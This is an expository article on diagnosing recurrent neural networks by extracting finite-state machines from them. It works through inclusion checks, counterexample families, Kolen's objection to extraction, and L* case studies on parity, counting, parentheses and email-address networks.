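# Diagnosing neural networks with extracted finite-state machines

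## Finite-state machines and what can be computed on them

A finite-state machine models a process that has finitely many conditions, called states, and moves between them as it reads symbols. *Finite-State Machines* (Erickson, 2025) gives the example of a railway clock with 720 states, one for each minute on a twelve-hour dial. Its only input symbol is the tick, which advances it by one minute. Because such a machine fits in a table, exact procedures can answer questions that no procedure can answer for computer programs in general: whether two machines always behave alike, whether a machine can ever break a written rule, and which input makes it do so soonest.

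The behaviour of a neural network that processes sequences depends on large arrays of trained numbers rather than a table, and reading those numbers explains very little. Since the 1990s researchers have therefore tried to build finite-state machines that imitate trained networks, a process called extraction. They work from either the network's internal states or its behaviour. If the imitation is good, the exact procedures for finite-state machines can be used to diagnose the network.

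The usual measure of a network, its score on a test set, is poorly suited to diagnosis because it is an average. A network can get 98 of 100 test sequences right and have made two isolated errors, or it can get the same score while failing on every sequence that contains a certain pattern, if only two of the 100 contain it. The score also doesn't cover situations missing from the test set, and since people tend to take training and test data from the same source, a gap in one is usually a gap in the other. Anyone who wants to repair the network, or to decide where to rely on it, needs to know the pattern behind its failures and what causes it.

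### From hidden states to a table

Recurrent neural networks, the simplest networks for sequences, read one symbol at a time and carry information from one symbol to the next only in a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write such a network as (k, f, h₀, g), where k is the number of entries in the vector and h₀ is the vector before any symbol is read. The function f computes the next vector from the current one and the incoming symbol, and g maps a vector to a verdict, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. To read the sequence x₁x₂…xₙ, the network computes h₁ = f(h₀, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), and so on up to hₙ. Its verdict on the sequence is g(hₙ).

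This is already an automaton of a kind, but an infinite one, since the vector can take infinitely many values. The infinity does real damage. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the network accepts any sequence at all. The proof shows that recurrent networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, machines that pick their next state by chance, for which the same question is undecidable. Most other questions worth asking about a recurrent network fall with this one. (On a real computer each number has finitely many digits, so strictly speaking the states are finite in number. But a hundred 32-bit numbers allow 2³²⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody is going to search those.)

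A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has the same parts without the infinity. It is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is the alphabet, a finite set of symbols.
- δ is the transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol.
- q₀ is the state in which every run starts.
- F is the set of accepting states, a subset of Q.

The DFA accepts a sequence if the run ends in F and rejects it otherwise. The sequences it accepts make up its language.

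The running example is a door with an access log. The log has three symbols: a for authorise, o for open and c for close. Every o must have an a somewhere before it, with no c between them. So "a o o c" is allowed, but "a o c o" is not. Written as a DFA, this rule is a specification, a precise statement of which sequences are allowed.

Suppose a recurrent network has learned from labelled logs to accept the lawful ones and reject the rest, and someone has extracted a machine from it. The machine and the specification happen to have the same three states but differ in one transition.

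| State | after a | after o | after c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unauthorised (start) | authorised | breach | unauthorised | accept |
| authorised | authorised | authorised | specification: unauthorised; machine: authorised | accept |
| breach | breach | breach | breach | reject |

In the machine, closing the door leaves the "authorised" state unchanged. The discrepancy is easy to see in a table this small. Extracted machines often have dozens or hundreds of states with no helpful names, so finding discrepancies in them requires the procedures below.

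A DFA only accepts or rejects its input, which is too little for a network that acts, such as one that plays a game or steers a robot. The natural model for those networks is a Moore machine, which Edward Moore described in 1956. It replaces the accepting set F with an output alphabet and a function that assigns one output to each state. A Moore machine for the door's bolt might hold the bolt in "unauthorised", release it in "authorised" and sound an alarm in "breach". The output depends only on the current state, so the latest symbol affects it only through the state it led to. A DFA is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject, so nearly everything that follows applies to both.

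### A state is a set of histories with the same future

The names in the table are labels for the reader. Mathematically, a state stands for a set of histories (sequences the machine might have read so far) that can be treated alike. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the machine accepts both uz and vz or rejects both. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who proved in 1957 that a language has a DFA exactly when the equivalence sorts all possible histories into finitely many classes. The smallest DFA for that language has one state per class.

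Under the door's specification, the histories "a", "a o" and "c a" are equivalent because any continuation is lawful after all three or after none. The histories "a" and "a c" are not equivalent. The continuation "o" separates them, since "a o" is lawful and "a c o" is a breach. The fault in the extracted machine is most usefully described as merging these two histories. Both lead to the same state, so no continuation can separate them in the machine.

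Minimisation also relies on this equivalence. Raw extractions usually contain more states than they need. An extraction from the door network might, for instance, return two "authorised" states, one for an open door and one for a shut door. Minimisation starts by splitting the states according to their verdict, so that "breach" stands alone and the other three stay together. It then looks for a symbol that sends two members of one group into different groups. The symbol o sends "unauthorised" to "breach" but keeps both "authorised" states among the accepting ones, so "unauthorised" splits off. No symbol separates the two "authorised" states, so they have the same future and the procedure merges them. Erickson gives a larger example, a fourteen-state machine that detects two 1s in a row. Deleting an unreachable state and merging states with the same future reduces it to three states.

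Every regular language has a smallest DFA that is unique apart from the names of its states. Two extracted DFAs that look very different may therefore accept the same language, and minimising both shows whether they do. Minimising also makes the result easier to read, since a person can keep three states in mind but not three hundred.

It is impossible to test a network on infinitely many continuations, so extraction has to find these classes by other means. One method groups hidden states, treating vectors that lie close together, or that become identical after coarse rounding, as one state. In another, an algorithm such as Angluin's L\* chooses sequences, runs the network on them and proposes a machine that fits every output. A third method merges recorded traces. For example, the passive learning algorithm in *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning* arranges the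 recorded sequences as a tree, with one state for every prefix, and then merges states as long as the result still fits the record.

Each method replaces "same future" with a condition that can be checked: the vectors are close, the histories agree on the continuations tried, or the record shows no conflict between them. Each method can therefore merge two histories that the network distinguishes. The merger of "a" with "a c" in the door machine may reflect what the network learned or may be an artifact of the extraction, and we cannot tell which from the table alone.

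### Checking the machine against the specification

A machine M with language L(M) obeys a specification S with language L(S) if L(M) ⊆ L(S), that is, if the specification allows every sequence the machine accepts. Testing this is called an inclusion check. Equality would be a stricter condition, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues give a practical reason not to require it, which is that a specification often covers only part of the task. For example, a network that recognises valid XML documents has to match tags nested to any depth, which no DFA can do. A DFA can still express the weaker requirement that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere later on, and an inclusion check tests whether the network meets it.

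Both languages are infinite, so nobody can compare them sequence by sequence. The product construction instead runs the machine and the specification together on the same input. Each of its states pairs one state from each automaton, and each symbol updates both. Each automaton has three states, so there are nine possible pairs, but only five can occur in a run. The labels in the left-hand column are only there to make the table easier to read.

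| Pair | Machine | Specification | after a | after o | after c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | unauthorised | unauthorised | cleared | refused | start |
| cleared | authorised | authorised | cleared | cleared | out of step |
| out of step | authorised | unauthorised | cleared | violation | out of step |
| violation | authorised | breach | violation | violation | violation |
| refused | breach | breach | refused | refused | refused |

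Inclusion fails exactly when a run can reach a violation, meaning a pair of states in which the machine accepts and the specification rejects. We can therefore check inclusion between two infinite sets by checking whether a small graph has a path from the start node to a violation.

A breadth-first search can answer this question. It reaches "cleared" and "refused" after one symbol, "out of step" after two, and "violation" after three, by the sequence "a c o". Because the search visits shorter paths first, this is the shortest sequence on which the machine breaks the rule. No other sequence of length three does so. The sequence means authorise, close, open, so it is a very readable counterexample to the claim that the machine meets its specification.

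The search also takes little computation. Esparza and Blondin (2023), in *Automata Theory*, recall that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott's 1959 paper, which founded much of the field, sketched a way to decide whether a DFA accepts any word by testing every word whose length is at most the number of states. For the door's five pairs, that means testing 364 words, and the count grows exponentially with the number of states. Following arrows takes linear time, and the door's product has fifteen arrows.

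This counterexample belongs to an infinite family, because the pair "out of step" in the product returns to itself after c. A run can repeat that loop any number of times before the final o, so every string a cⁿ o with n ≥ 1 is a counterexample, starting with "a c o" and "a c c o". Khmelnitsky and colleagues use the term faulty flow for a loop that turns one counterexample into a family in this way. Every member of the family passes through the same step, in which the machine is in "authorised", reads c and stays there. Redirecting that one arrow to "unauthorised" makes the machine's table identical to the specification's, so a single wrong transition accounts for infinitely many wrong verdicts.

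The product also shows that the two verdicts agree in four of the five pairs. A run can enter the fifth, "violation", only by reading o in the pair "out of step", and it is in that pair only when a close has come after the last authorisation. So the machine gives the correct verdict on every log, of any length, in which the door never opens after a close without a new authorisation. It also never rejects a lawful log, since no reachable pair combines the machine's "breach" with an accepting state of the specification. The machine applies a simpler rule than the specification does, rejecting a log exactly when the door opens before the first authorisation.

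The same machine can get very different test scores, depending almost entirely on which sequences it is tested on. It scores 100 per cent if the test logs come from a building where people always authorise again before reopening, plus a few forged logs that begin with an unauthorised opening. On all 27 possible sequences of length three, it makes one mistake. On all 59,049 sequences of length ten, it makes 18,579 mistakes, nearly a third.

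Some faults can be found without constructing a product. A reachability search on the machine alone shows that no path leads from its "authorised" state back to "unauthorised", so an authorisation can never lapse. Anyone who knows what a door is for would recognise this as a fault.

Inclusion and reachability are both instances of model checking, which means deciding by exhaustive search whether a finite model satisfies a specification. Engineers often write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such as "after every close, no opening until an authorisation". Standard methods translate such a formula into an automaton, and the search then runs as before. If the search finds no violation, the model contains none of any length. This guarantee, which random testing cannot provide, is the main reason to want a finite machine.

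### What carries over to the network

All of these results describe a table with three rows, not the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out two ways in which checking an extracted machine can mislead. The network may not share a violation found on the machine, and a clean result is only as reliable as the machine's approximation of the network. Any input that produces a violation on the machine must therefore be rerun on the network, and a clean result proves nothing about the network without a bound on how far the two can differ.

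Running the door network on "a c o" shows whether the counterexample is genuine. If the network accepts the sequence, it violates the specification, whether or not the extraction was accurate. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, because only the extracted machine breaks the rule on that sequence. The sequence is still useful because the machine and the network disagree on it. This shows that the network distinguishes "a" from "a c", so the extraction can split the state that wrongly merged them and try again.

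A family of counterexamples needs more care than a single one. The machine is in exactly the same state after one c as after fifty, but each further c may shift the network's hidden state a little, so the network could accept "a c o" and reject the same string with fifty c's. Each member of the family therefore needs its own rerun on the network, and no finite number of reruns establishes the pattern for every number of c's.

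Clean results are harder to trust, even when the extracted machine has high fidelity. Fidelity is the share of sequences on which the machine and the network give the same output. It differs from accuracy on the task, since a machine extracted from a faulty network should reproduce the faults. Because fidelity is an average, it can hide a rare fault, just as a test score can. Suppose the door network ignores closes, but a careless extraction returns the specification itself. This machine agrees with the network on 26 of the 27 sequences of length three, a fidelity of 96 per cent. The inclusion check passes trivially because it compares the specification with itself, but the network still wrongly accepts "a c o".

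It would be better to prove agreement, which is possible in principle for some networks. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies feedforward networks, which take one input of fixed size and carry nothing over from step to step. For networks built from the common ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether an extracted rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to verify, but no known method confirms every true rule in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is harder for recurrent networks. If a specification forbids every sequence, checking inclusion means deciding whether the network accepts any sequence at all, which Bollig proves undecidable.

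The network violates the specification when it accepts a sequence that the specification forbids. Suppose the machine M has passed its inclusion check against the specification S, so that L(M) ⊆ L(S). Then M rejects every forbidden sequence, so every violation is a sequence that the network accepts and M rejects. If a randomly drawn sequence is of that kind with probability below ε, it is a violation with probability below ε too. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove their statistical guarantee this way.

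To estimate the probability, one draws random sequences and checks whether the network accepts any that the machine rejects. If such sequences had a total probability of ε or more, N independent draws would miss them all with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). Setting N = ln(1/γ)/ε keeps this below a chosen risk γ. With ε and γ both at 0.0005, the values in their experiments, the test requires about 15,200 sequences without a disagreement. Their procedure repeats the test whenever it proposes a new machine, and each repetition gives a bad machine another chance to pass, so it draws roughly 1,400 extra sequences for each round.

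The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the sequences. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues make every symbol equally likely and end the sequence with a fixed probability at each step. A door network might follow the rule perfectly until somebody closes the door forty times in a row, and then lose track. Among random sequences of forty symbols, about one in 12 quintillion is all closes. A sample of 15,200 sequences, or even 15 billion, would almost certainly contain no such run, so the bound could be correct even though closing the door forty times would still trigger the fault.

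## A parity network that generalises and a counting network that fails at 73

A door network that loses track after forty closes would pass almost any test made of short logs. The same problem can arise whenever people train a network on short sequences and then use it on long ones. An extracted machine can help because its arrows show whether long sequences reach states that short ones don't. One small network learned to tell whether a count is odd or even, which takes two states, and it is still right on sequences a thousand times longer than any in its training data. A second learned to match one count against another, which no finite number of states can do for every length, and it first fails at 73.

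### Why the parity network works at any length

The parity network comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025). It reads 0s and 1s and has to output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. A two-state DFA can do this by switching state at every 1 and staying in the same state at every 0. The network has a hidden state of 100 numbers. It started from small random weights and was trained for 1,000 passes over all 2,046 sequences of up to ten symbols, with no regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions). Van Rossem and Saxe tested it on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

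The extraction method assigns each training sequence a state, which is the network's hidden vector after reading it, and draws an arrow for each further symbol to the resulting vector. Two vectors count as one state if they are less than one hundredth of the standard deviation of all the vectors apart. Repeating this throughout training shows how the machine develops. At first it has only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then grows into a complete tree in which every sequence has its own state, so the network has in effect memorised its training data. Around the time the training error reaches zero, states begin to merge, until every arrow leads to a state already in the machine. At that point the error falls on sequences of all lengths at once.

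The tree and the closed machine fit the training data equally well, but the tree ends after ten symbols. An eleventh symbol takes the network to a vector that no training example has constrained, so its output there is unreliable.

The closed machine has no such edge. To see why, suppose that every ten-symbol sequence w ends at the same vector as some shorter sequence u. The network gives w and u the same output and is right about both, so they have the same parity. Now append a symbol x to each. The next vector depends only on the current vector and the symbol, so wx and ux also share a vector and therefore an output. Since ux has at most ten symbols, the network learned the right output for it in training. That output is also right for wx, because wx and ux have the same parity. Repeating this step covers every longer sequence.

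The argument holds only if the merged vectors are identical, but the extraction shows only that they are close. If the gap between two merged vectors doubled at every symbol, it would grow from 0.01 standard deviations to more than 1 within seven symbols. The correct answers at length 10,000 are good evidence that the gap doesn't grow like this on the sequences tested, but they don't prove it for all sequences.

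Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks with different amounts of data and different starting weights. All of them fitted their training data, so training accuracy could not be used to identify the ones that generalised. On 30 sequences of length 100, accuracy jumped from chance (50 per cent) to 100 per cent once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. The number of extracted states fell across the same boundary.

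It is less obvious why training should merge anything, since the network gains no credit for sequences it never sees. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two sequences need the same output, their vectors are close together, and the network is right about only one of them. Moving the other vector towards the correct one improves its output, because nearby vectors produce similar outputs. Training by small corrections can therefore pull the two together. In their simplified model of one such pair, the vectors merge if the two sequences need the same output after every continuation in the training data and if

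C < N · G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. G, which is below 1, measures the scale of the starting weights, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. More data, smaller starting weights and longer sequences all make a merger easier.

The requirement about continuations applies the "same future" test for automaton states to the training data only. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment passed it. Many pairs that could have merged did not, especially among the shortest sequences, so the final machine has far more than two states. Minimisation reduces it to exactly the two-state machine for parity, so the extra states do not reflect distinctions the task requires.

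Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between vectors never fell during training, which suggests that the mergers are not an artifact of all the vectors shrinking together under a fixed threshold. They also found similar behaviour on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states.

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) reports a related effect. Its method extracts machines by merging recorded traces, but merges two states only if their verdicts match and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. Extraction worked better when the network was trained past the point of perfect accuracy, because the extra training compressed its states. But the algorithm does the merging, so a loop in the extracted machine may come from a loose similarity threshold rather than from the network. The parity study also uses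 a threshold, but a very tight one, and it supports the loops with tests on inputs far longer than those used in training.

### Why the counting network fails

The second network had to learn the strings aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory vector alongside its hidden state. Their network's memory vector and hidden state have only three numbers each. It reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol, including the marker that ends the string. It counts as accepting a string if it predicts the end marker at the right place.

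They trained networks in 3,360 configurations and kept the network with the best validation score, which was trained on strings up to n = 21. It handles every string up to n = 72 correctly, but from n = 73 it starts to accept strings with one b too few.

It is probably a coincidence that the first failure comes soon after n = 71, the longest length used to select the network. The validation strings ran from n = 22 to n = 71, and the validation score weighted each length by how often the training grammar would generate it. This gave n = 22 about 39 million times the weight of n = 71, so a mistake at 71 would hardly have affected the choice.

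The network scores 77.3 per cent on test strings from n = 1 to n = 1,500, but this is the share of individual predictions it gets right from the first b onwards. If it fails on every string with n above 72, it gets fewer than 5 per cent of whole strings right.

Lan and colleagues examined the network's outputs and memory to find the cause. One of the three memory values rises with the a's and falls with the b's, as a counter should, but it doesn't quite count to 73 and drops slightly below zero near the end of the string. The network also gives some probability to the end marker one step too early. Lan and colleagues describe this as a count that seems to leak. They say the role of the other two memory values is unclear, and that these could complement the counter.

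A small calculation shows how little leakage this would take. An LSTM updates each memory value by the rule

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ,

where fₜ is the fraction of the old value it keeps and iₜ · gₜ is what it adds. A perfect counter has fₜ = 1 and adds 1 for each a and −1 for each b. Suppose instead that it keeps 1 − ε of the old value at each step. With one b still to come, a perfect counter holds 1 and the leaky one holds about 1 − n²ε. If the network ends the string once the value falls below one half, a leak of about one part in 10,500 is enough to cause the first error at n = 73. At n = 21 the same counter still holds 0.96, so the training strings would barely reveal the problem. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of the network.

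An LSTM of the same size can count correctly for every n. Lan and colleagues showed this by setting the weights of one by hand so that one memory value always equals the number of a's minus the number of b's. Its average prediction error on the training data is 0.358, the same to three digits as the trained network's, so the usual training objective barely favours the perfect counter.

Lan and colleagues did not extract a finite-state machine, but we can work out from automata theory how many states one would need. The histories a³ and a⁴ have different futures, since "bbb" completes the first but not the second. The same holds for any two different numbers of a's, so the full language has infinitely many classes of histories and no DFA can recognise it. If n is at most N, the smallest DFA has 2N + 2 states: N + 1 for the a's read so far, N for the b's still due, and one for strings that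 can no longer be valid. That comes to 44 states for the training lengths and 146 for the lengths the network gets right.

Apart from the state for failed strings, this machine is a chain of counts with no loops, and observing one more length adds two states. An accurate machine extracted from strings up to n = 21 would correctly show that the network succeeds by keeping a separate state for each count, but it would give no grounds for trusting the network at n = 22 or n = 73. Only a machine built from longer strings could show the fault, as a path that accepts 73 a's followed by 72 b's. A loop among the a's would be a warning sign about the extraction, because it would let the machine accept strings with extra a's, most of which the network would probably reject.

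Any task that needs an unlimited count has this problem, such as matching nested parentheses with no depth limit. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting a counter automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a counter attached, from an LSTM. They base this on earlier work in which LSTMs learned to count and simpler recurrent networks did not. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned languages no DFA can recognise.

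Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, proves that a recurrent network of finite size with noise in its state can carry out only finite-state computations. Even the hand-built counter relies on exact arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, its count would stick at 16,777,216, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine, but one with far too many states for anyone to read.

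### Kolen's objection

The leak is a mild case of a problem that John Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) raised against extraction in general. An observer may treat two hidden vectors as one state because they are very close, but they are different states if the network later produces different outputs from them.

Kolen's example is a network with three units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He starts it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some points give A and others B, and after fifty steps they have spread over the whole region in which the network moves. An observer who treated the ball as one state would find its behaviour unpredictable, although the network is deterministic, and using smaller states would only delay the split.

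His other argument concerns the observer's choice of categories. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l of nearly equal length. Across wheels of many speeds, these records form a language that requires matching two counts, as aⁿbⁿ does. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the records of the same wheels form a language from a still more complex class. Kolen and Jordan Pollack had already argued in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993) that changing how, or how finely, a system is observed can alter both the number of apparent states and the class of machine needed to describe them.

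Kolen accepts extraction as a way of designing a finite-state machine, since the engineer then throws the network away. That reasoning doesn't cover diagnosis, which makes claims about the network itself. If rerunning the network confirms a failure, the failure is real, however arbitrary the extracted states were. But Kolen's objection casts doubt on the explanation that the network fails or succeeds because it has those particular states.

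### What the replies establish

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) partition the hidden vectors according to the network's behaviour. They start with two regions, the vectors the network accepts and those it rejects, and split them using the procedure for minimising finite-state machines. They prove that if the splitting ends with each region having one next region for each symbol, the resulting machine matches the network on every string.

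A computer can only do this approximately, on a grid of points, so Blair and Pollack ran it on both a coarse grid and a fine one. They used networks with two hidden units, trained on the Tomita languages, seven simple regular languages that serve as a standard test. If the extracted machine stays small on the finer grid, the network is probably a finite-state machine, but if it keeps growing, the network probably isn't.

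| Language to learn | Training epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| "10" repeated | 600 | 341 | 881 |
| no "000" | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| no "000", trained longer | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| even number of 0s and of 1s | 800 | 21 | 7 |

All of these networks had learned their training strings. The one for "no 000" became a four-state machine between epochs 371 and 372, when its weights changed by only 0.004. Three of the seven, including the one for "10" repeated, still showed no sign of being finite-state after 10,000 epochs. So it is possible to determine whether a network has finitely many states, and some do not. But the method is impractical for large networks, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Two hidden units need 250,000 points at the finer resolution, and the parity network's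 hundred units would need 500¹⁰⁰.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, answer Kolen with experiments on the same seven languages. They trained networks from random initial hidden states, grouped the hidden vectors into clusters and found extraction "very insensitive" to the initial state, provided there were enough clusters. This only partly answers Kolen, whose concern is that nearby vectors in one trained network drift apart. Varying the starting point for training does not test that directly. When a cluster led to several others on the same symbol, they also kept only the most frequent transition, which discards the evidence Kolen predicted. In some cases the extracted machine was more accurate than the network on long strings. This is useful to someone who wants an accurate machine, but it would hide the network's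 failures from someone trying to diagnose them.

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic those of the minimal machine, so the states of such a network are not the observer's invention. According to the online text *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a network counts as a given machine only if each state has its own region of vectors and each symbol carries every point in that region into the region of the correct next state. Extraction checks this condition only at the points its sampled sequences visit, which leaves open whether the theorem applies to the network being studied.

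In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 regular languages, trained a network on each, and fitted a decoder to predict the minimal automaton's current state from the network's hidden vector. A linear decoder did as well as more flexible ones, but neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Accuracy was high once they merged a few of the automaton's states into groups. In a language of simple email addresses, the first states to merge included two in which the automaton reads runs of the letters a to d, at different places in the address.

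Fewer groups are easier to predict, but the chosen groups did better than random ones, so the networks' hidden vectors reflect the structure of the automaton at least coarsely. But Michalenko and colleagues knew the right automaton in advance, which someone diagnosing a network usually does not. The groups are also hard to interpret. For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that had truly merged the states would misclassify one of the two resulting sequences, while a network that classifies both correctly keeps the difference in a form that the decoder missed. To find out which is the case, one can take a history that leads to each state, add a continuation that separates them, and run both sequences on the network.

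## Parentheses and email networks that pass every test and are still wrong

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) builds a machine by finding continuations that separate histories, without being given the right automaton in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied it to trained recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). They extracted small, accurate machines from many networks. They also found simple errors in networks that had scored 100 per cent on both training and test data.

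### How L\* builds a machine

L\* relies on answers to two kinds of question. A membership question is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, and running the network answers it. An equivalence question is whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every sequence. If it doesn't, the answer has to include a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the two disagree.

L\* records the answers to its membership questions in an observation table. Each row stands for a history and each column for a continuation, and each cell shows whether the network accepts the two joined together. L\* treats histories with identical rows as one state.

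When L\* is applied to a door network that has learned its rule perfectly, it starts with one column, the empty continuation, and runs the network on the empty log and on "a", "o" and "c". The network rejects only "o", so "o" gets its own state. In three more runs, the network also rejects "o a", "o o" and "o c". Every one-symbol extension of a known state now has the same row as a known state, so the table is closed and L\* can read a machine off it. This first machine has two states and rejects every log that contains an o.

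The equivalence question then produces the counterexample "a o", which the network accepts and the machine rejects. The machine had been in the same state after "a" as after the empty history, but the network rejects "o" on its own. L\* adds a column for "o", and "a" becomes a third state. The table is closed again after 17 runs in total.

| History | no continuation | continuation "o" |
|---|---|---|
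| empty | accept | reject |
| a | accept | accept |
| o | reject | reject |
| c | accept | reject |
| a a | accept | accept |
| a o | accept | accept |
| a c | accept | reject |
| o a, o o, o c | reject | reject |

The row for "a c" matches the row for the empty history, so closing the door leads back to the start, and the machine is identical to the specification. A network that ignores the door closing would accept "a c o". That changes one cell, so the row for "a c" matches the row for "a" instead, and L\* returns the faulty machine from the first section.

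L\* proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far. If the network's language is regular and every answer is correct, L\* ends with the smallest DFA for that language. According to *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), it runs in time polynomial in the size of that DFA and the total length of the counterexamples.

### Approximating the equivalence question

Bollig's undecidability proof implies that no algorithm can answer the equivalence question for every recurrent network. Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the proposed machine with a second approximation of the network, which they build from its hidden states.

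They divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and explore it from the network's starting vector, using one sample vector per region to decide where each symbol leads. This gives a rough automaton whose states are the regions. They run it in step with the machine from L\*, much as in the product construction, and look for conflicts.

The simplest conflict is a sequence that the network and the machine classify differently. L\* uses this sequence as a counterexample to refine the machine.

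A conflict can also arise when two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the machine. Suppose the door network's vectors for "a" and "a c" fall in one region, while the machine is in "authorised" after the first and "unauthorised" after the second. The machine is minimal, so some continuation separates these two states, in this case "o". The rough automaton gives "a o" and "a c o" the same verdict and the machine gives them different ones, so at least one of the two is wrong about the network. Running both sequences on the network settles it:

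- If the network accepts both, the machine is wrong about "a c o", which is therefore a counterexample.
- If the network accepts "a o" and rejects "a c o", the machine is right and the region is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues split the region with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. This adds one region, and the search continues.

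The procedure runs each counterexample on the network before returning it, so every one is a case where the machine and network disagree. The procedure also separates the final machine's states only on the basis of sequences that the network classifies differently. This partly answers Kolen, because the regions only guide the search and do not become the machine's states.

Acceptance of a machine by the procedure is much weaker evidence, because the rough automaton can share the machine's mistakes. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) measured the effect of two safeguards: a first split that creates up to about a thousand regions, and a hundred random test sequences before any machine is accepted. They used LSTMs with 500 units that had learned random ten-state languages perfectly. With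 the safeguards, the extracted machines had 100 per cent fidelity. Without them, the procedure accepted the first machine every time, and fidelity was about 55 per cent.

### The parentheses networks

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to accept strings of letters and parentheses in which the parentheses balance. The GRU is related to the LSTM but has a simpler memory. Each network had two layers of 50 units and was trained on about 44,600 strings, with parentheses nested up to eleven deep. Both classified every training string correctly and scored at least 99.9 per cent on random strings of up to 28 symbols.

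The random strings were a weak test of nesting. When all 26 letters and both parentheses are equally likely, only about one in 160 strings of length 28 is balanced and has one pair of parentheses inside another. About one in 6,000 is balanced and reaches a depth of three, so a network could misclassify all of these and still score 99.9 per cent.

No DFA can match parentheses at every depth, so L\* could only produce approximations. Each machine was right up to some depth, and each counterexample, such as "(())" and then "((()))", raised that depth by one. The network classified all these counterexamples correctly, so the errors were in the machines. The machines grew like the chain of counts that a DFA needs for aⁿbⁿ.

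The GRU broke the pattern after depth eight. It accepted the next counterexample, a deeply nested string with the letter v near its centre and unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The search took about 42 seconds to reach this point. The next machine no longer matched balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth.

The GRU failed at a depth that its training data covered, unlike the counting network in the previous section, which failed on strings much longer than its training strings. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of its deepest training examples. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by changing those examples and retraining.

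They also ran L\* with random sampling instead of the region-based search, and gave each method 400 seconds per network. The percentages below show how often the machine agreed with the network on the network's training strings, and the depths are the greatest at which a machine still handled balanced parentheses correctly.

| Network | Fidelity, region-based | Fidelity, random | Depth, region-based | Depth, random |
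|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

On the GRU, random sampling took 32.6 seconds to find "(()i)ma" and found nothing after that, so it missed the unbalanced string. How well random sampling works depends on the language. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues report that it was enough to recover all seven Tomita languages, where informative strings are common.

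### The email network and two kinds of counterexample

The email network was an LSTM with 100 units, trained to accept simple addresses, which consist of a name, an @, a domain, and then ".com", ".net" or ".co." with two more letters. Weiss and colleagues trained it on 40,000 strings, half of them valid, and tested it on another 2,000. It got all 42,000 right. In less than five seconds, their search found its second counterexample, "25.net", which the network accepts although it has no @. Both methods received a valid address as a counterexample at the start, and random sampling found no others in 400 seconds.

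A counterexample in L\* is a string on which the machine and the network disagree, which doesn't necessarily mean that the network is wrong. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the two is right about the task, and the correct verdict for the string shows which.

| String | Machine | Network | Correct verdict | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | reject | accept | accept | machine |
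| @@y.net | accept | reject | reject | machine |
| 25.net | reject | accept | reject | network |
| 5x.nem | reject | accept | reject | network |
| 0ch.nom | accept | reject | reject | machine |
| 9s.not | accept | reject | reject | machine |
| 2hs.net | reject | accept | reject | network |

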